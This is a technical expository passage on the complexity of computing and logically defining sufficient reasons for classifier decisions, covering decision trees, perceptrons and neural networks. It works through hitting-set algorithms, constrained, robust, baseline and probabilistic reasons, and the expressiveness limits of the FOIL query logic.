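For a decision tree, one SAT formula can express "there is a reason with at most k features", and a satisfying assignment gives such a reason. Binary search over k then finds a smallest reason, using at most seven solver calls for 100 features. Arenas and colleagues prove more generally that, for models on which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time, a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle is enough for a broad family of optimisation queries, including this one.

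Neural networks have no such translation into a single SAT formula of polynomial size unless NP = Σ2. Solvers can instead split the two quantifiers between two programs, one that generates a candidate reason and one that searches for a completion that refutes it.

The link between the two is the *flipping set*, a set of features that we can change in x to change its class. The minimal flipping sets are the contrastive explanations from earlier. A sufficient reason must *hit* every flipping set, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each, since otherwise we could change the class by changing only features the reason leaves free. Conversely, if y is not sufficient, some completion of y has the other class, and the features where that completion differs from x form a flipping set that y does not hit. So the sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that hit every flipping set. Hitting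 the minimal ones is enough, so a smallest reason is a smallest set that hits all of them.

There may be too many flipping sets to list, so the method collects them only as it needs them:

1. Find a smallest set of features that hits all the flipping sets found so far.
2. Check whether this candidate is a sufficient reason. If it is, return it.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample and restore its changed features to their values in x one at a time, as long as the class stays flipped. Add the features that remain changed to the list and return to step 1.

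For f at (1,1,1,1), the minimal flipping sets are {x1}, {x2,x3} and {x2,x4}. The method starts without knowing any of them, and one possible run is:

| Round | Known flipping sets | Candidate | Counterexample | New flipping set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The empty set | (0,0,0,0) | {x1} |
| 2 | {x1} | {x1} | (1,0,0,0) | {x2,x3} |
| 3 | {x1}, {x2,x3} | {x1,x3} | (1,0,1,0) | {x2,x4} |
| 4 | {x1}, {x2,x3}, {x2,x4} | {x1,x2} | None | None |

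In round 1, the counterexample changes all four features. If we restore x4, x3 and x2, the applicant is still rejected because they have no job, so only x1 remains changed. In round 2, we can restore x4, but restoring x2 or x3 as well would lead to acceptance.

The candidate in round 4 is sufficient. It is also a smallest reason, because any sufficient reason must hit all three known flipping sets, and no set with fewer than two features does. In round 3, the solver could equally have proposed {x1,x2}, and the run would have ended without finding {x2,x4}.

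Each candidate's size is a lower bound on the size of the answer. If we stop early, the length of a minimal reason from the deletion algorithm gives an upper bound. For example, if the candidates have reached seven features and the deletion algorithm has found a reason with nine, the smallest reason has between seven and nine. The number of rounds can be exponential, and step 1 is itself NP-hard, though SAT and integer programming solvers often handle it well.

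On a decision tree, we can list the minimal flipping sets. Each leaf of the opposite class gives one set, which consists of the features on its path whose value in x differs from the value the path requires. Changing those features sends x to that leaf, and any other flipping set contains one of these sets. The tree for f has three negative leaves, which give the three sets above. A smallest flipping set is therefore easy to find on a tree. A smallest reason is still hard to find, because it must hit every set on a list that may be long, and finding a smallest set that does so is hard even with the whole list available.

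### Necessary and relevant features

Sometimes we want to know about one feature rather than a whole reason, as when a rejected applicant asks whether her marital status played a part. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one minimal reason and, as before, necessary if it appears in every one. For f at (1,1,1,1), all four features are relevant, but only x1 is necessary. At (1,0,1,1), the only minimal reason is {x1,x3,x4}, so x2 is not relevant.

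Feature i is necessary if every sufficient reason for the decision on x includes it. One check decides this, even though the definition has a "for all" over reasons and another over the completions of each reason. Sufficiency is monotone, so if some sufficient reason omits feature i, then x with only feature i left undefined is also sufficient. Feature i is therefore necessary exactly when this partial input is not sufficient. With binary features, the partial input has two completions, x itself and x with feature i flipped. We run the classifier on both and compare the results, which takes polynomial time even for neural networks.

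Deciding whether a feature is relevant is harder. Feature i is relevant exactly when some sufficient reason y contains i and stops being sufficient without it. If we shrink such a y to a minimal reason, i must remain, because no part of y without i is sufficient. Deciding relevance is therefore in NP for models where sufficiency can be checked in polynomial time, and in Σ2 for networks.

Checking whether a feature i is relevant takes polynomial time on decision trees, because i is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. If F is a minimal flipping set that contains i, then fixing i and every feature outside F gives a sufficient reason, since the features still free cannot flip the class. This reason fails without i, because freeing i allows the flip again. Conversely, if y is a sufficient reason that fails without i, then freeing i turns the free features into a flipping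 set, and every minimal flipping set among them must contain i. We can therefore decide relevance by listing the tree's minimal flipping sets and checking whether any of them contains i.

For perceptrons, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Suppose all the weights are positive whole numbers, the threshold is t, x is all ones, and feature i has weight 1. Then i is relevant exactly when some of the other weights add up to t − 1, so that adding i's weight brings the sum up to the threshold. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. With weights 2, 2 and 1 and threshold 4, for instance, the last feature is irrelevant although its weight is positive, because no selection of the other two weights adds up to 3.

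Finding a smallest reason is hard for trees but easy for perceptrons, while the reverse is true of deciding relevance.

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

These reversals matter for c-interpretability, the measure by which Barceló and colleagues compare classes of models. The measure matches common opinion on neural networks, because checking a reason, finding a smallest one and finding the fewest changes that flip a decision are all harder for networks than for FBDDs or perceptrons, under standard assumptions. But even in their own results, neither FBDDs nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall, because finding a smallest reason is easier for perceptrons and counting completions is easier for FBDDs.

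The proposal also applies to comparing shallow and deep networks, but this requires a finer measure than the usual complexity classes. Those classes don't separate the two, since the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. The researchers therefore use *parameterised complexity*, which measures how the computation required depends on a chosen number, here the number of features we may change. For networks whose weights have few digits, and under an unproven assumption about this theory, they show that finding the fewest changes is harder with 36 layers than with 6. They have no such result for sufficient reasons.

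The ranking also depends on whether a query concerns one decision or many. *Unifying Formal Explanations* considers reasons that only need to preserve the class with a given probability. For a single decision, finding a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for neural networks. If the probability is an average over a fixed dataset, the task takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks.

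Complexity classes describe how hard a problem becomes in the worst case as models grow, but a user has one model. A decision tree with 20 features has about a million candidate reasons for any decision, and a computer can check them all quickly even though the general problem is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on worst cases as a limitation of their framework and suggest looking for parameters that better predict difficulty in practice.

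Low complexity also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the answer. For example, a perceptron with 1,000 features might accept when at least 500 of them are 1. Ranking the features finds a smallest reason for accepting the all-ones instance almost instantly, but that reason lists 500 features. The rule "at least half of the features are 1" explains the decision far better, but no sufficient reason can express it.

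## Changing which inputs the universal quantifier covers

A sufficient reason must preserve the decision for every completion, including inputs that never occur, so it can be longer than necessary. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of a hospital where doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, and a classifier's reason for some decision is "the patient takes A and does not take B". No patient who takes A also takes B, so the second condition only rules out patients who do not exist.

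Unlikely inputs can lengthen a sufficient reason just as impossible ones do. The earlier perceptron that accepts when at least 500 of its 1,000 features are 1 needs a long reason for the all-ones instance only because one completion sets every free feature to 0. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) report the complaint that this worst-case condition makes sufficient reasons too rigid for practical use. Researchers have responded by changing which completions the "for all" covers, or how many of them must keep the class.

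### Domain constraints

Let Γ(z) be a condition that holds for the instances that can occur. We require x to satisfy it and restrict the quantifier to completions that do too:

SR_Γ(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ Γ(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z) ∧ Γ(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

In the lending example, suppose that everyone who owns a house also has a steady job, so x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1. FOIL can express this with two parameters, u = (⊥,1,⊥,⊥) and v = (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), as Γ(z) = (u ⊆ z → v ⊆ z). For the applicant (1,1,1,1), {x2} is now a sufficient reason because the possible completions all have x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and f accepts them. The other minimal reason is still {x1,x3,x4}, but x1 is no longer necessary because {x2} omits it.

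Monotonicity still holds, because fixing more features can only remove inputs from the quantifier's range. The deletion algorithm therefore still works. When it tries the features in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, it drops x1, keeps x2 because f rejects the possible applicant (0,0,1,1), and then drops x3 and x4.

Gorji and Rubin show that existing programs can find these reasons without modification. To explain an acceptance, one counts every impossible input as accepted, which turns f into Γ → f. Here that function is x2 ∨ (x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4), and its prime implicants are the two reasons above. To explain a rejection, one counts the impossible inputs as rejected. Gorji and Rubin also prove that every minimal reason found without the constraint contains a minimal reason found with it. Adding the constraint therefore never lengthens the smallest reason, and it can shorten it from n features to one,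 as when x1 = 1 implies that all the other features are 1.

Some constraints come from the subject matter, such as course prerequisites, and others from how people encode data. A *one-hot encoding* represents a category, such as the month, by one binary feature per value, exactly one of which is 1. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict outcomes for patients with head injuries, with age and four other categories encoded this way. For one patient, the path through the tree has five tests. Ignoring the one-hot constraint gives a reason with four features, two of which rule out age groups 6 and 7. With the constraint, "age group 1" can replace both, which leaves three features.

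If impossible inputs counted as rejected, the reason for this acceptance would have to fix all 25 one-hot features, because freeing any of them would allow an impossible patient.

The reason with three features applies to fewer patients than the one with four, which covers age groups 1 to 5. Dropping a feature from a reason always extends it to more inputs when there are no constraints, but with constraints a shorter reason can be less general. Gorji and Rubin give no rule for choosing between a shorter reason and a more general one.

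The new reason also includes a feature that the patient's path never tests. In a second experiment, on finished games of noughts and crosses, one reason for predicting that X won is that the centre, the middle right and the bottom middle are blank and O holds the bottom right corner. This reason includes no square held by X. It is correct because the blanks rule out a draw and block every line through that corner, and O has too few moves to complete another line. But it relies on the rules of the game as much as on the classifier.

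Constrained reasons therefore suit a reader who knows Γ and cares about real cases. They are less suitable for an auditor who wants to know what the model itself tests, because {x2} does not show that the bank also requires a job. They also fail if Γ is wrong. If a homeowner without a job applies, the bank rejects (0,1,0,0) even though that applicant satisfies {x2}.

When nobody can write the constraint down, a program can try to recognise realistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds a function called a *context indicator* to the query, which marks whether each input belongs to the expected distribution. If it marks every input as belonging, the query is the ordinary one.

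If Γ can be evaluated in polynomial time, checking a reason stays in coNP and finding a smallest one stays in Σ2. But for simple models, Γ can make the check harder. Suppose a tree tests only whether a = 1, and Γ is a ∨ ψ for some CNF formula ψ that does not mention a. For an instance with a = 1, the empty reason is sufficient exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable, so the check is coNP-complete.

For trees, the check still takes polynomial time if Γ is a 2CNF or a Horn formula, like the rule about homeowners. For each reachable leaf of the opposite class, we test whether some input satisfying Γ leads there. For perceptrons, the check can be hard even with such a Γ. Suppose each feature represents a vertex of a graph, the perceptron accepts when at least t features are 1, and Γ requires that no two adjacent vertices are both 1. The perceptron rejects the all-zeros instance, and the empty reason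 is sufficient for that decision exactly when the graph has no independent set of size t. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so the check is coNP-complete.

### Neighbourhoods

Sometimes we only need to know whether a decision would stay the same under small changes to the input. With binary features, we can let at most r free features change. A set of features is then sufficient if it contains at least one feature from every flipping set of size at most r. For f at (1,1,1,1) with r = 1, the only such flipping set is {x1}, so x1 alone is a sufficient reason. The other two minimal flipping sets have two features each, so they also count when r = 2, and the sufficient reasons are the same as the original ones.

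With real-valued features, we can let each free feature move by at most ε. The perceptron with weights (3, 2, −1, 1) and threshold 2 gives the input (1,1,0,1) a score of 6, which is 4 above the threshold. A free feature with weight w can lower the score by at most ε|w|, so the decision stays the same as long as the absolute weights of the free features add up to at most 4/ε.

| ε | Total weight that can stay free | Smallest reason |
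|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | Empty |
| 1 | 4 | {x1} |
| 2 | 2 | {x1,x2} |
| 5 | 0.8 | All four features |

The answer depends heavily on ε, and the empty reason for ε = 0.5 means only that no small change affects the decision. Monotonicity also holds here, because fixing a feature never moves an input further from x.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) call these *robust* sufficient reasons. They prove that deciding whether a neural network's decision has one with at most k features is Σ2-complete, as it is for ordinary sufficient reasons.

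The real-valued coordinates of a counterexample might be too long to write down, so the proof that the problem is in Σ2 relies on guessing which ReLU units are active instead of guessing the coordinates. Once the active units are known, the network is linear, and linear programming can check whether a counterexample exists.

The hardness proof adapts the one for binary features. It uses ReLU units to sum | |xᵢ − ½| − ½ | over all features. This sum is zero when every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The new network gives any input with a positive sum the same class as x, so only binary inputs can be counterexamples.

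Their proof uses ε > 1, so that the neighbourhood contains every binary input. A smaller ε does not make the worst case easier, because the network's first layer can rescale its inputs. If we divide the input by 15 and have the network multiply it by 15, a radius of 1.5 becomes 0.1. By contrast, if the features are binary and r is fixed, there are only about nʳ inputs to try. Checking a reason then takes polynomial time even for neural networks, and the question about k features is in NP.

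### Baselines

We can also set the free features to their values in one fixed vector b, called a *baseline*. A set of features is then sufficient if the classifier gives the same class to x and to the input that takes x's values on the set and b's values elsewhere. This removes the universal quantifier, so we can check a reason by running the classifier once.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for neural networks with baselines, deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP-complete, one level below Σ2. It is in NP because we can guess the set of features and run the network once. To prove hardness, they start from a CNF formula φ with n variables. If the all-ones assignment satisfies φ, then φ is satisfiable and no construction is needed. Otherwise, they build a network for φ ∨ (x1 ∧ … ∧ xn) and ask about the all-ones instance, with the all-zeros vector as the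 baseline. Choosing which features to fix is then the same as choosing which variables are 1. A reason with at most n − 1 features therefore exists exactly when φ is satisfiable.

On decision trees, finding a smallest baseline reason takes polynomial time, whereas finding a smallest ordinary one is NP-hard. The path to each leaf of x's class determines which features must come from x and which from b, so we find the smallest set of features from x that reaches each leaf and keep the smallest overall. For f at (1,1,1,1) with the all-zeros baseline, the two positive leaves give {x1,x2} and {x1,x3,x4}.

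These match the ordinary minimal reasons only because turning features on never makes f reject, so filling in the remaining features from the baseline gives the worst completion. If the baseline is (1,0,0,0), {x2} is enough, because the baseline already includes a job.

Monotonicity can also fail, as it does for g = ¬x1 ∨ x2 at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). The classifier accepts (0,0), so the empty set is sufficient. Fixing only x1 gives (1,0), which g rejects, and fixing both features gives (1,1), which it accepts. If the deletion algorithm tests x2 first, it keeps x2, drops x1 and returns {x2}, although the empty set is already sufficient.

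A baseline is most convincing when it has a natural meaning. For language models, Bassan and colleagues suggest the mask token, which stands for a missing word during training. But an input that mixes real values with baseline values may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The objection about impossible inputs then applies even more strongly, because the verdict depends on that single input. Bassan and colleagues respond by training networks on such mixed inputs to output reasons for their own decisions.

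### Probabilities

For a *δ-sufficient reason*, at least a share δ of the completions must keep the class, but not necessarily all of them. For f at (1,1,1,1), the share is 5/16 with nothing fixed, 5/8 with x1 fixed, 3/4 with x1 and x3 fixed, and 1 with x1 and x2 fixed. If δ is 0.6, x1 (having a job) is a δ-sufficient reason by itself.

Requiring the decision to hold for most completions instead of all of them can make reasons much shorter. For the perceptron with 1,000 features, fixing about 70 of them at 1 makes at least 99% of completions positive, whereas a strict guarantee requires fixing 500. But the shorter reason has exceptions, and an applicant can't tell from it whether someone with the same listed features was one of them.

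Relaxing the requirement also breaks monotonicity, since adding a feature to a sufficient reason can make it insufficient. For g at (1,1), the share of inputs accepted is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with x1 fixed and 1 with both fixed. With δ = 3/4, the empty reason is sufficient, {x1} is not, and {x1,x2} is. Fixing x1 = 1 lowers the share because it excludes the inputs with x1 = 0, all of which g accepts.

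Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature example in which no single feature can be dropped from the full instance. At (1,1,1), the share is 5/8 with nothing fixed but only 1/2 with any two features fixed, as happens with a classifier that rejects exactly the inputs with a single 0. With δ = 5/8, the full instance passes the test of dropping one feature at a time, but it is not minimal, because the empty reason is sufficient.

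#### Counting completions

To check a δ-sufficient reason, we have to compare a count of completions with a threshold. The class PP covers such comparisons, including whether most assignments satisfy a formula. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete when ½ ≤ δ < 1. NP^PP is NP with an oracle for PP. Here the NP part chooses the features and the oracle compares the count with the threshold. The proof is for classifiers written as Boolean formulas, and the hardness carries over to neural networks.

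Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a formula Φ can be set so that most assignments to the others satisfy it. A reason can only use values from x, so the researchers give each of the k variables a copy, and in x they set the original to 0 and the copy to 1. Fixing the original then sets the variable to 0, and fixing the copy sets it to 1. If any variable differs from its copy in a completion, an extra random bit determines whether the output is flipped. Those completions split evenly between the classes, so the majority depends only on completions in which every variable matches its copy. Further steps handle the limit on the number of features and other values of δ.

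Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So replacing "all completions" with "most completions" makes the question, in the worst case, at least as hard as one with any fixed number of quantifier alternations.

| Values of the free features | Monotone? | Checking a reason for a neural network | Is there a reason with at most k features? |
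|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Yes | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Allowed by a polynomial-time Γ | Yes | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Real values within ε of the input | Yes | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Taken from a baseline | No | One run | NP-complete |
| Random, with share at least δ | No | PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

In practice, sampling makes the check much easier than its complexity class implies. Regardless of the number of features, about 1,400 random completions can distinguish a share of at least 0.95 from one of at most 0.85 with an error probability below one in a thousand. The check is hard only when the share is very close to the threshold. Wäldchen and colleagues show that ignoring these borderline cases lowers the complexity to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve efficiently with a small chance of error.

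Sampling does not help choose the features. Even if we ignore borderline shares, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. A reason has at most d features, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee.

#### Decision trees

We can compute the exact share for a decision tree by adding up the fractions of completions that reach each leaf. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) uses this to show that the question about k features is in NP for trees. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient reason on a tree for any fixed δ.

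More surprisingly, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves the same for minimal reasons when δ is part of the input. For δ = 1, the deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason easily. For smaller values, we may have to consider many parts of a reason, because a part can be a reason even when no larger proper part is. The core of the proof shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a partial instance has a proper part with at least as large a share of positive completions. The journal version adds that good approximations cannot be computed efficiently either, under a widely believed hypothesis.

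We can get around this by accepting a *locally minimal* reason, which stops being sufficient if we drop any single feature. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that finding one takes polynomial time for decision trees and several other kinds of model. However, a locally minimal reason can still contain a smaller sufficient reason, as in the example with three features, where the whole instance is locally minimal.

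Arenas and colleagues also identify two kinds of tree for which a truly minimal reason is easy to find. In the first, only a bounded number of features appear both inside and outside any subtree. The second is monotone trees, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an acceptance into a rejection, as with f. To explain an acceptance by a monotone tree, we can first drop every feature whose value is 0, which never lowers the share. Each remaining feature has the value 1, so fixing it never lowers the share. Any set of these features that contains a sufficient reason is therefore sufficient too, so the deletion algorithm returns a minimal reason.

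#### Which distribution, and whose decision

Counting all completions equally still gives weight to impossible inputs. We can avoid this by drawing the free features from a realistic distribution, conditional on the fixed ones. When δ = 1, the reason must hold for every input with positive probability, regardless of the exact probabilities. This is the same as the domain constraint, with Γ as the set of inputs that can occur.

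In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues treat finding strict and probabilistic reasons as one task, which is to find a small set of features S with v(S) ≥ δ. For the decision on a single input x, v(S) is the probability that the classifier gives x's class to a random input that agrees with x on S. For a *global* reason, v(S) is this probability averaged over random inputs x.

They prove that averaging restores monotonicity. If the values of the features in S are fixed and the classifier accepts a fraction p of the matching inputs, two random matching inputs get the same class with probability p² + (1−p)². Fixing one more feature splits these inputs into groups whose values of p average to the old one. Since p² + (1−p)² is convex, its average over the groups is at least as large as before. For g with all four inputs equally likely, the average is 5/8 with no features fixed,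 3/4 with x1 fixed and 1 with both fixed. The drop from 3/4 to 1/2 at (1,1) still occurs, but gains at the inputs with x1 = 0 outweigh it.

The deletion algorithm therefore finds minimal global reasons, and on decision trees with independent features it does so in polynomial time. Smallest global reasons are also easier to approximate than smallest reasons for a single decision. For neural networks with a fixed dataset and independent features, a greedy algorithm that adds one feature at a time comes within a constant factor of the smallest global reason's size. For a single decision, no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one point. But a global reason lists features without their values, so it cannot explain why the bank rejected a particular applicant.

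## What the basic logic cannot say, and how its cost grows with alternation

FOIL can define sufficient reasons and minimal reasons, but not smallest ones. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula φ(x,y) is true exactly when y is a smallest sufficient reason for x, even if the classifiers are all decision trees. Restricting the classifiers to trees doesn't change what FOIL can express, because every Boolean function has a decision tree, though perhaps a huge one, and the truth of a FOIL formula depends only on the function the classifier computes.

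FOIL can handle any particular size. For example, y defines at most one feature if

¬∃z ∃w (z ⊂ w ∧ w ⊂ y),

because a vector with two or more defined features has a proper part with one, which in turn has a proper part with none. Longer chains give "at most two", "at most three" and so on, so FOIL has a formula for "x has a sufficient reason with at most three features". But each such formula works for one size only, and a smallest reason can have any number of features.

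FOIL can still define some smallest sets. In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas and colleagues consider *determinant feature sets*, sets of features whose values determine the class of every input. Such a set must include every feature that changes the class of some input when flipped. These features are also enough, because flipping the others one at a time never changes the class. They therefore form the only minimal determinant set, which is also the smallest, so FOIL can define it through minimality. For the lending rule f, it contains all four features. This approach does not work for sufficient reasons, because minimal reasons for the same decision can differ in size.

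### A game that compares two models

The proof for smallest reasons uses the *Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game*, a standard tool for showing that a logic cannot express something. Two players, the spoiler and the duplicator, play on the structures of two models for k rounds. In each round, the spoiler picks a vector from either structure, and the duplicator answers with a vector from the other. The duplicator wins if, after the last round, two vectors chosen from one structure are equal, or one subsumes the other, exactly when the same is true of their partners, and each vector is positive exactly when its partner is.

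The spoiler wins in two rounds on two classifiers that reject everything, one with a single feature and one with two. The spoiler first picks (1,⊥) from the larger structure. If the duplicator answers (⊥), the spoiler picks (⊥,⊥), which is a proper part of (1,⊥), and (⊥) has no proper part for the duplicator to answer with. If the duplicator answers (0) or (1), the spoiler picks (1,1), which extends (1,⊥), and neither (0) nor (1) has an extension.

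The spoiler's strategy corresponds to the formula ∃x (∃y (y ⊂ x) ∧ ∃z (x ⊂ z)), which is true only in the larger structure. This formula has three quantifiers, but they are nested at most two deep, so its *quantifier rank* is 2. According to a classical theorem, the duplicator can always win the k-round game exactly when the two structures satisfy the same formulas of rank at most k. If the formulas have free variables, the game starts with the corresponding vectors already paired.

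Suppose that some formula φ(x,y) of rank k defined smallest reasons. Arenas and colleagues compare two models of a kind we met earlier, which accept when either the first or the second block of features is all 1. At the all-ones instance, the two blocks are the only minimal reasons.

| | First block | Second block | Is the second block a smallest reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3ᵏ features | 3ᵏ features | Yes, tied with the first |
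| Model B | 3ᵏ features | 3ᵏ + 1 features | No, the first is shorter |

Let x be the all-ones instance and y the second block. Then φ(x,y) would have to be true in A and false in B. But the duplicator can win k rounds from this position, so φ has the same truth value in both. For a formula of rank 3, both blocks have 27 features in A, while in B the first has 27 and the second has 28.

We again write the chosen vectors under one another and sort the features by the pattern in their column. Whether one vector subsumes another depends only on which patterns occur, not on how often. So does acceptance, because a vector is positive exactly when it has no ⊥ and at least one block has no 0. The duplicator therefore wins if, at the end, the same patterns occur in corresponding blocks of the two models.

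At the start, each block is one group of features. Every new vector splits each group into up to three parts, according to whether the vector has 0, 1 or ⊥ at each feature. The first blocks have the same size, so the duplicator copies the spoiler's splits exactly. In the second blocks, the duplicator ensures that when r rounds remain, corresponding groups either have the same size or both have at least 3ʳ features.

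The duplicator can always follow this rule. Suppose the spoiler splits a group of at least 3ʳ features. At most two of the three parts have fewer than 3ʳ⁻¹ features. The duplicator copies the sizes of those parts exactly, which leaves enough features to give every other part at least 3ʳ⁻¹. For example, if one round remains and the groups have four and three features, the duplicator can answer (0,1,⊥,⊥) with (0,1,⊥). After the last round, corresponding groups have the same size or both have at least one feature, so the same patterns occur in both models.

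Arenas and colleagues prove the result for a single block in one lemma and combine the blocks with another. The first lemma requires at least 3ᵏ features, but their proof gives the blocks only 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ + 1. Using 3ᵏ, as above, repairs the argument.

### Comparing sizes

The missing ingredient is a way to compare sizes. Arenas and colleagues add a predicate ⪯, where x ⪯ y is true if y defines at least as many features as x. If we write x ≺ y when y defines strictly more, the definition of a smallest reason becomes

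MinimumSR(x,y) = SR(x,y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬SR(x,z)).

This is the formula for MinimalSR with ≺ in place of ⊂. For f at (1,1,1,1), the partial instance y = (1,⊥,1,1) satisfies MinimalSR but not MinimumSR, because z = (1,1,⊥,⊥) is sufficient and defines fewer features.

We can now also express the bound from the earlier question, "is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?", in the logic. We supply any vector u with k defined features as a parameter and evaluate ∃y (SR(x,y) ∧ y ⪯ u). Only the number of defined features in u matters, so for k = 2, u could be (0,0,⊥,⊥) or (⊥,1,⊥,0).

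FOIL needs both ⊆ and ⪯, because neither can define the other. If ⊆ could define ⪯, we could replace ⪯ in MinimumSR with its definition and get a FOIL formula for smallest reasons, but no such formula exists.

In the other direction, no formula built from ⪯ alone can define ⊆. The relation ⪯ depends only on how many features each vector defines, so swapping two vectors that define the same number of features preserves the truth value of every such formula. But swapping (⊥,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,⊥) does not preserve ⊆, because (⊥,⊥,0,0) is a part of the first and not of the second.

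### Every formula has a level

Each fixed FOIL formula belongs to some level of the polynomial hierarchy. We can find an upper bound on this level by moving all the quantifiers to the front and grouping neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind into blocks. A formula with k blocks is in Σk if it starts with "there exists" and in Πk if it starts with "for all".

This follows from the form of the classes. The number of quantified vectors is fixed and each has n entries, so their total length is polynomial. After we choose the vectors, only a fixed combination of tests for Pos and ⊆ remains. These tests take polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks.

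This bound also implies that FOIL probably cannot count completions. Checking whether at least half of the completions of y keep the class is PP-hard for neural networks, as we saw with δ-sufficient reasons. If a FOIL formula expressed this condition, PP would lie within one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and by Toda's theorem the whole hierarchy would collapse to a fixed level.

Counting also matters for other kinds of explanation, such as SHAP scores, which measure a feature's influence on a decision with a weighted sum of counts of positive completions. In the FOIL paper, Arenas and colleagues suggest that a practical language would need an operator for such counts and a way to iterate over sets of features. They also suggest a separate Pos predicate for each model, so that one query could test whether two models differ on some kind of input.

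### Hardness at every level

Arenas and colleagues prove that for every k, some fixed FOIL formula is Σk-hard to evaluate, even on decision trees. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no single level of it covers all of FOIL on trees, and a program that makes polynomially many calls to a SAT solver cannot evaluate every FOIL query on them.

The proof uses *quantified Boolean formulas* over a classifier. Such a formula divides the features into blocks and attaches a quantifier to each. The earlier question "can we set x1 and x2 so that f accepts whatever x3 and x4 are?" is an example:

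∃{x1,x2} ∀{x3,x4} f.

FOIL quantifies over whole vectors, so it needs parameters to mark the blocks. Let u₁ = (1,1,⊥,⊥) and u₂ = (⊥,⊥,1,1), where the 1s only show which features belong to the block. Let Same(u,y) be the syntactic condition that u and y define the same features. The question then becomes

∃y₁ [Same(u₁,y₁) ∧ ∀y₂ (Same(u₂,y₂) → ∀z ((y₁ ⊆ z ∧ y₂ ⊆ z) → Pos(z)))].

Together, y₁ and y₂ define every feature, so exactly one z extends both. The formula is true for f because we can take y₁ = (1,1,⊥,⊥). Each of the four possible values of y₂ then gives one of the four instances that begin with 1, 1, and f accepts them all. For more blocks, we add more parameters and quantifiers. The formula depends only on the number of blocks, so it works for any number of features.

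If the classifier is an arbitrary Boolean formula, deciding such questions with k + 1 quantifier blocks, starting with "there exists", is Σₖ₊₁-complete. Arenas and colleagues prove that the problem is one level lower on decision trees, where it is Σₖ-complete if k is odd, so that the last block is "for all".

Once we have chosen values for all the other quantifier blocks, the final "for all" is an AllPos check, which takes linear time on a tree. This leaves k blocks followed by a linear-time test, which is the form of Σk.

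To see why the problem is no easier than that, we can use a construction from the FOIL paper, which turns a CNF formula into a tree with the help of one extra "for all". Take the CNF of f, x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x4), and repeat the first clause to make four. The tree first tests two new features, a1 and a2, which select a clause, and then tests the variables of that clause:

| a1, a2 | The tree accepts when |
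|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x1 |
| 0, 1 | x2 ∨ x3 |
| 1, 0 | x2 ∨ x4 |
| 1, 1 | x1 |

The tree T accepts for all values of a1 and a2 exactly when x1 to x4 satisfy every clause, so f is satisfiable exactly when ∃{x1,x2,x3,x4} ∀{a1,a2} T is true. A CNF with m three-literal clauses needs about log₂ m selectors and a tree with at most about 4m tests. Deciding whether such a CNF is satisfiable is NP-complete, so the problem with two quantifier blocks is NP-hard on trees.

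The same construction works for longer sequences of quantifiers. For odd k, the standard Σk-complete problem has k alternating blocks that begin and end with "there exists", followed by a CNF. Replacing the CNF with a tree adds one block of selectors at the end, which gives k + 1 blocks. The even levels follow because a formula that is hard for one level is hard for all levels below it.

Using a decision tree instead of a neural network therefore lowers the complexity by only one alternation, as we saw with smallest reasons. Queries with more alternations remain hard on trees even though the final check is easy.

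### Decisions that survive any single change

Hard queries don't have to be long or artificial. The FOIL paper's example concerns positive decisions that would stay the same if any one feature changed. Arenas and colleagues call such an instance *stable*. In the earlier terminology, no feature value is necessary for the decision. Given a partial instance x, the query is whether some completion is both positive and stable:

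ψ(x) = ∃y [x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y) ∧ ∀z (Diff(y,z) → Pos(z))]

Here Diff(y,z) is the syntactic condition that y and z are complete and differ in exactly one feature.

For f, the answer is always no, because every accepted applicant would lose the loan by losing their job. If the bank instead accepted anyone with at least two of the four features, (1,1,1,0) would be stable, since the applicant would still have at least two features after any single change.

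We can check a proposed y by running the classifier on y and its n neighbours. The query is therefore in NP for any model that runs in polynomial time, even though it has a "for all" after its "there exists". Arenas and colleagues prove that the query is NP-hard on decision trees and OBDDs.

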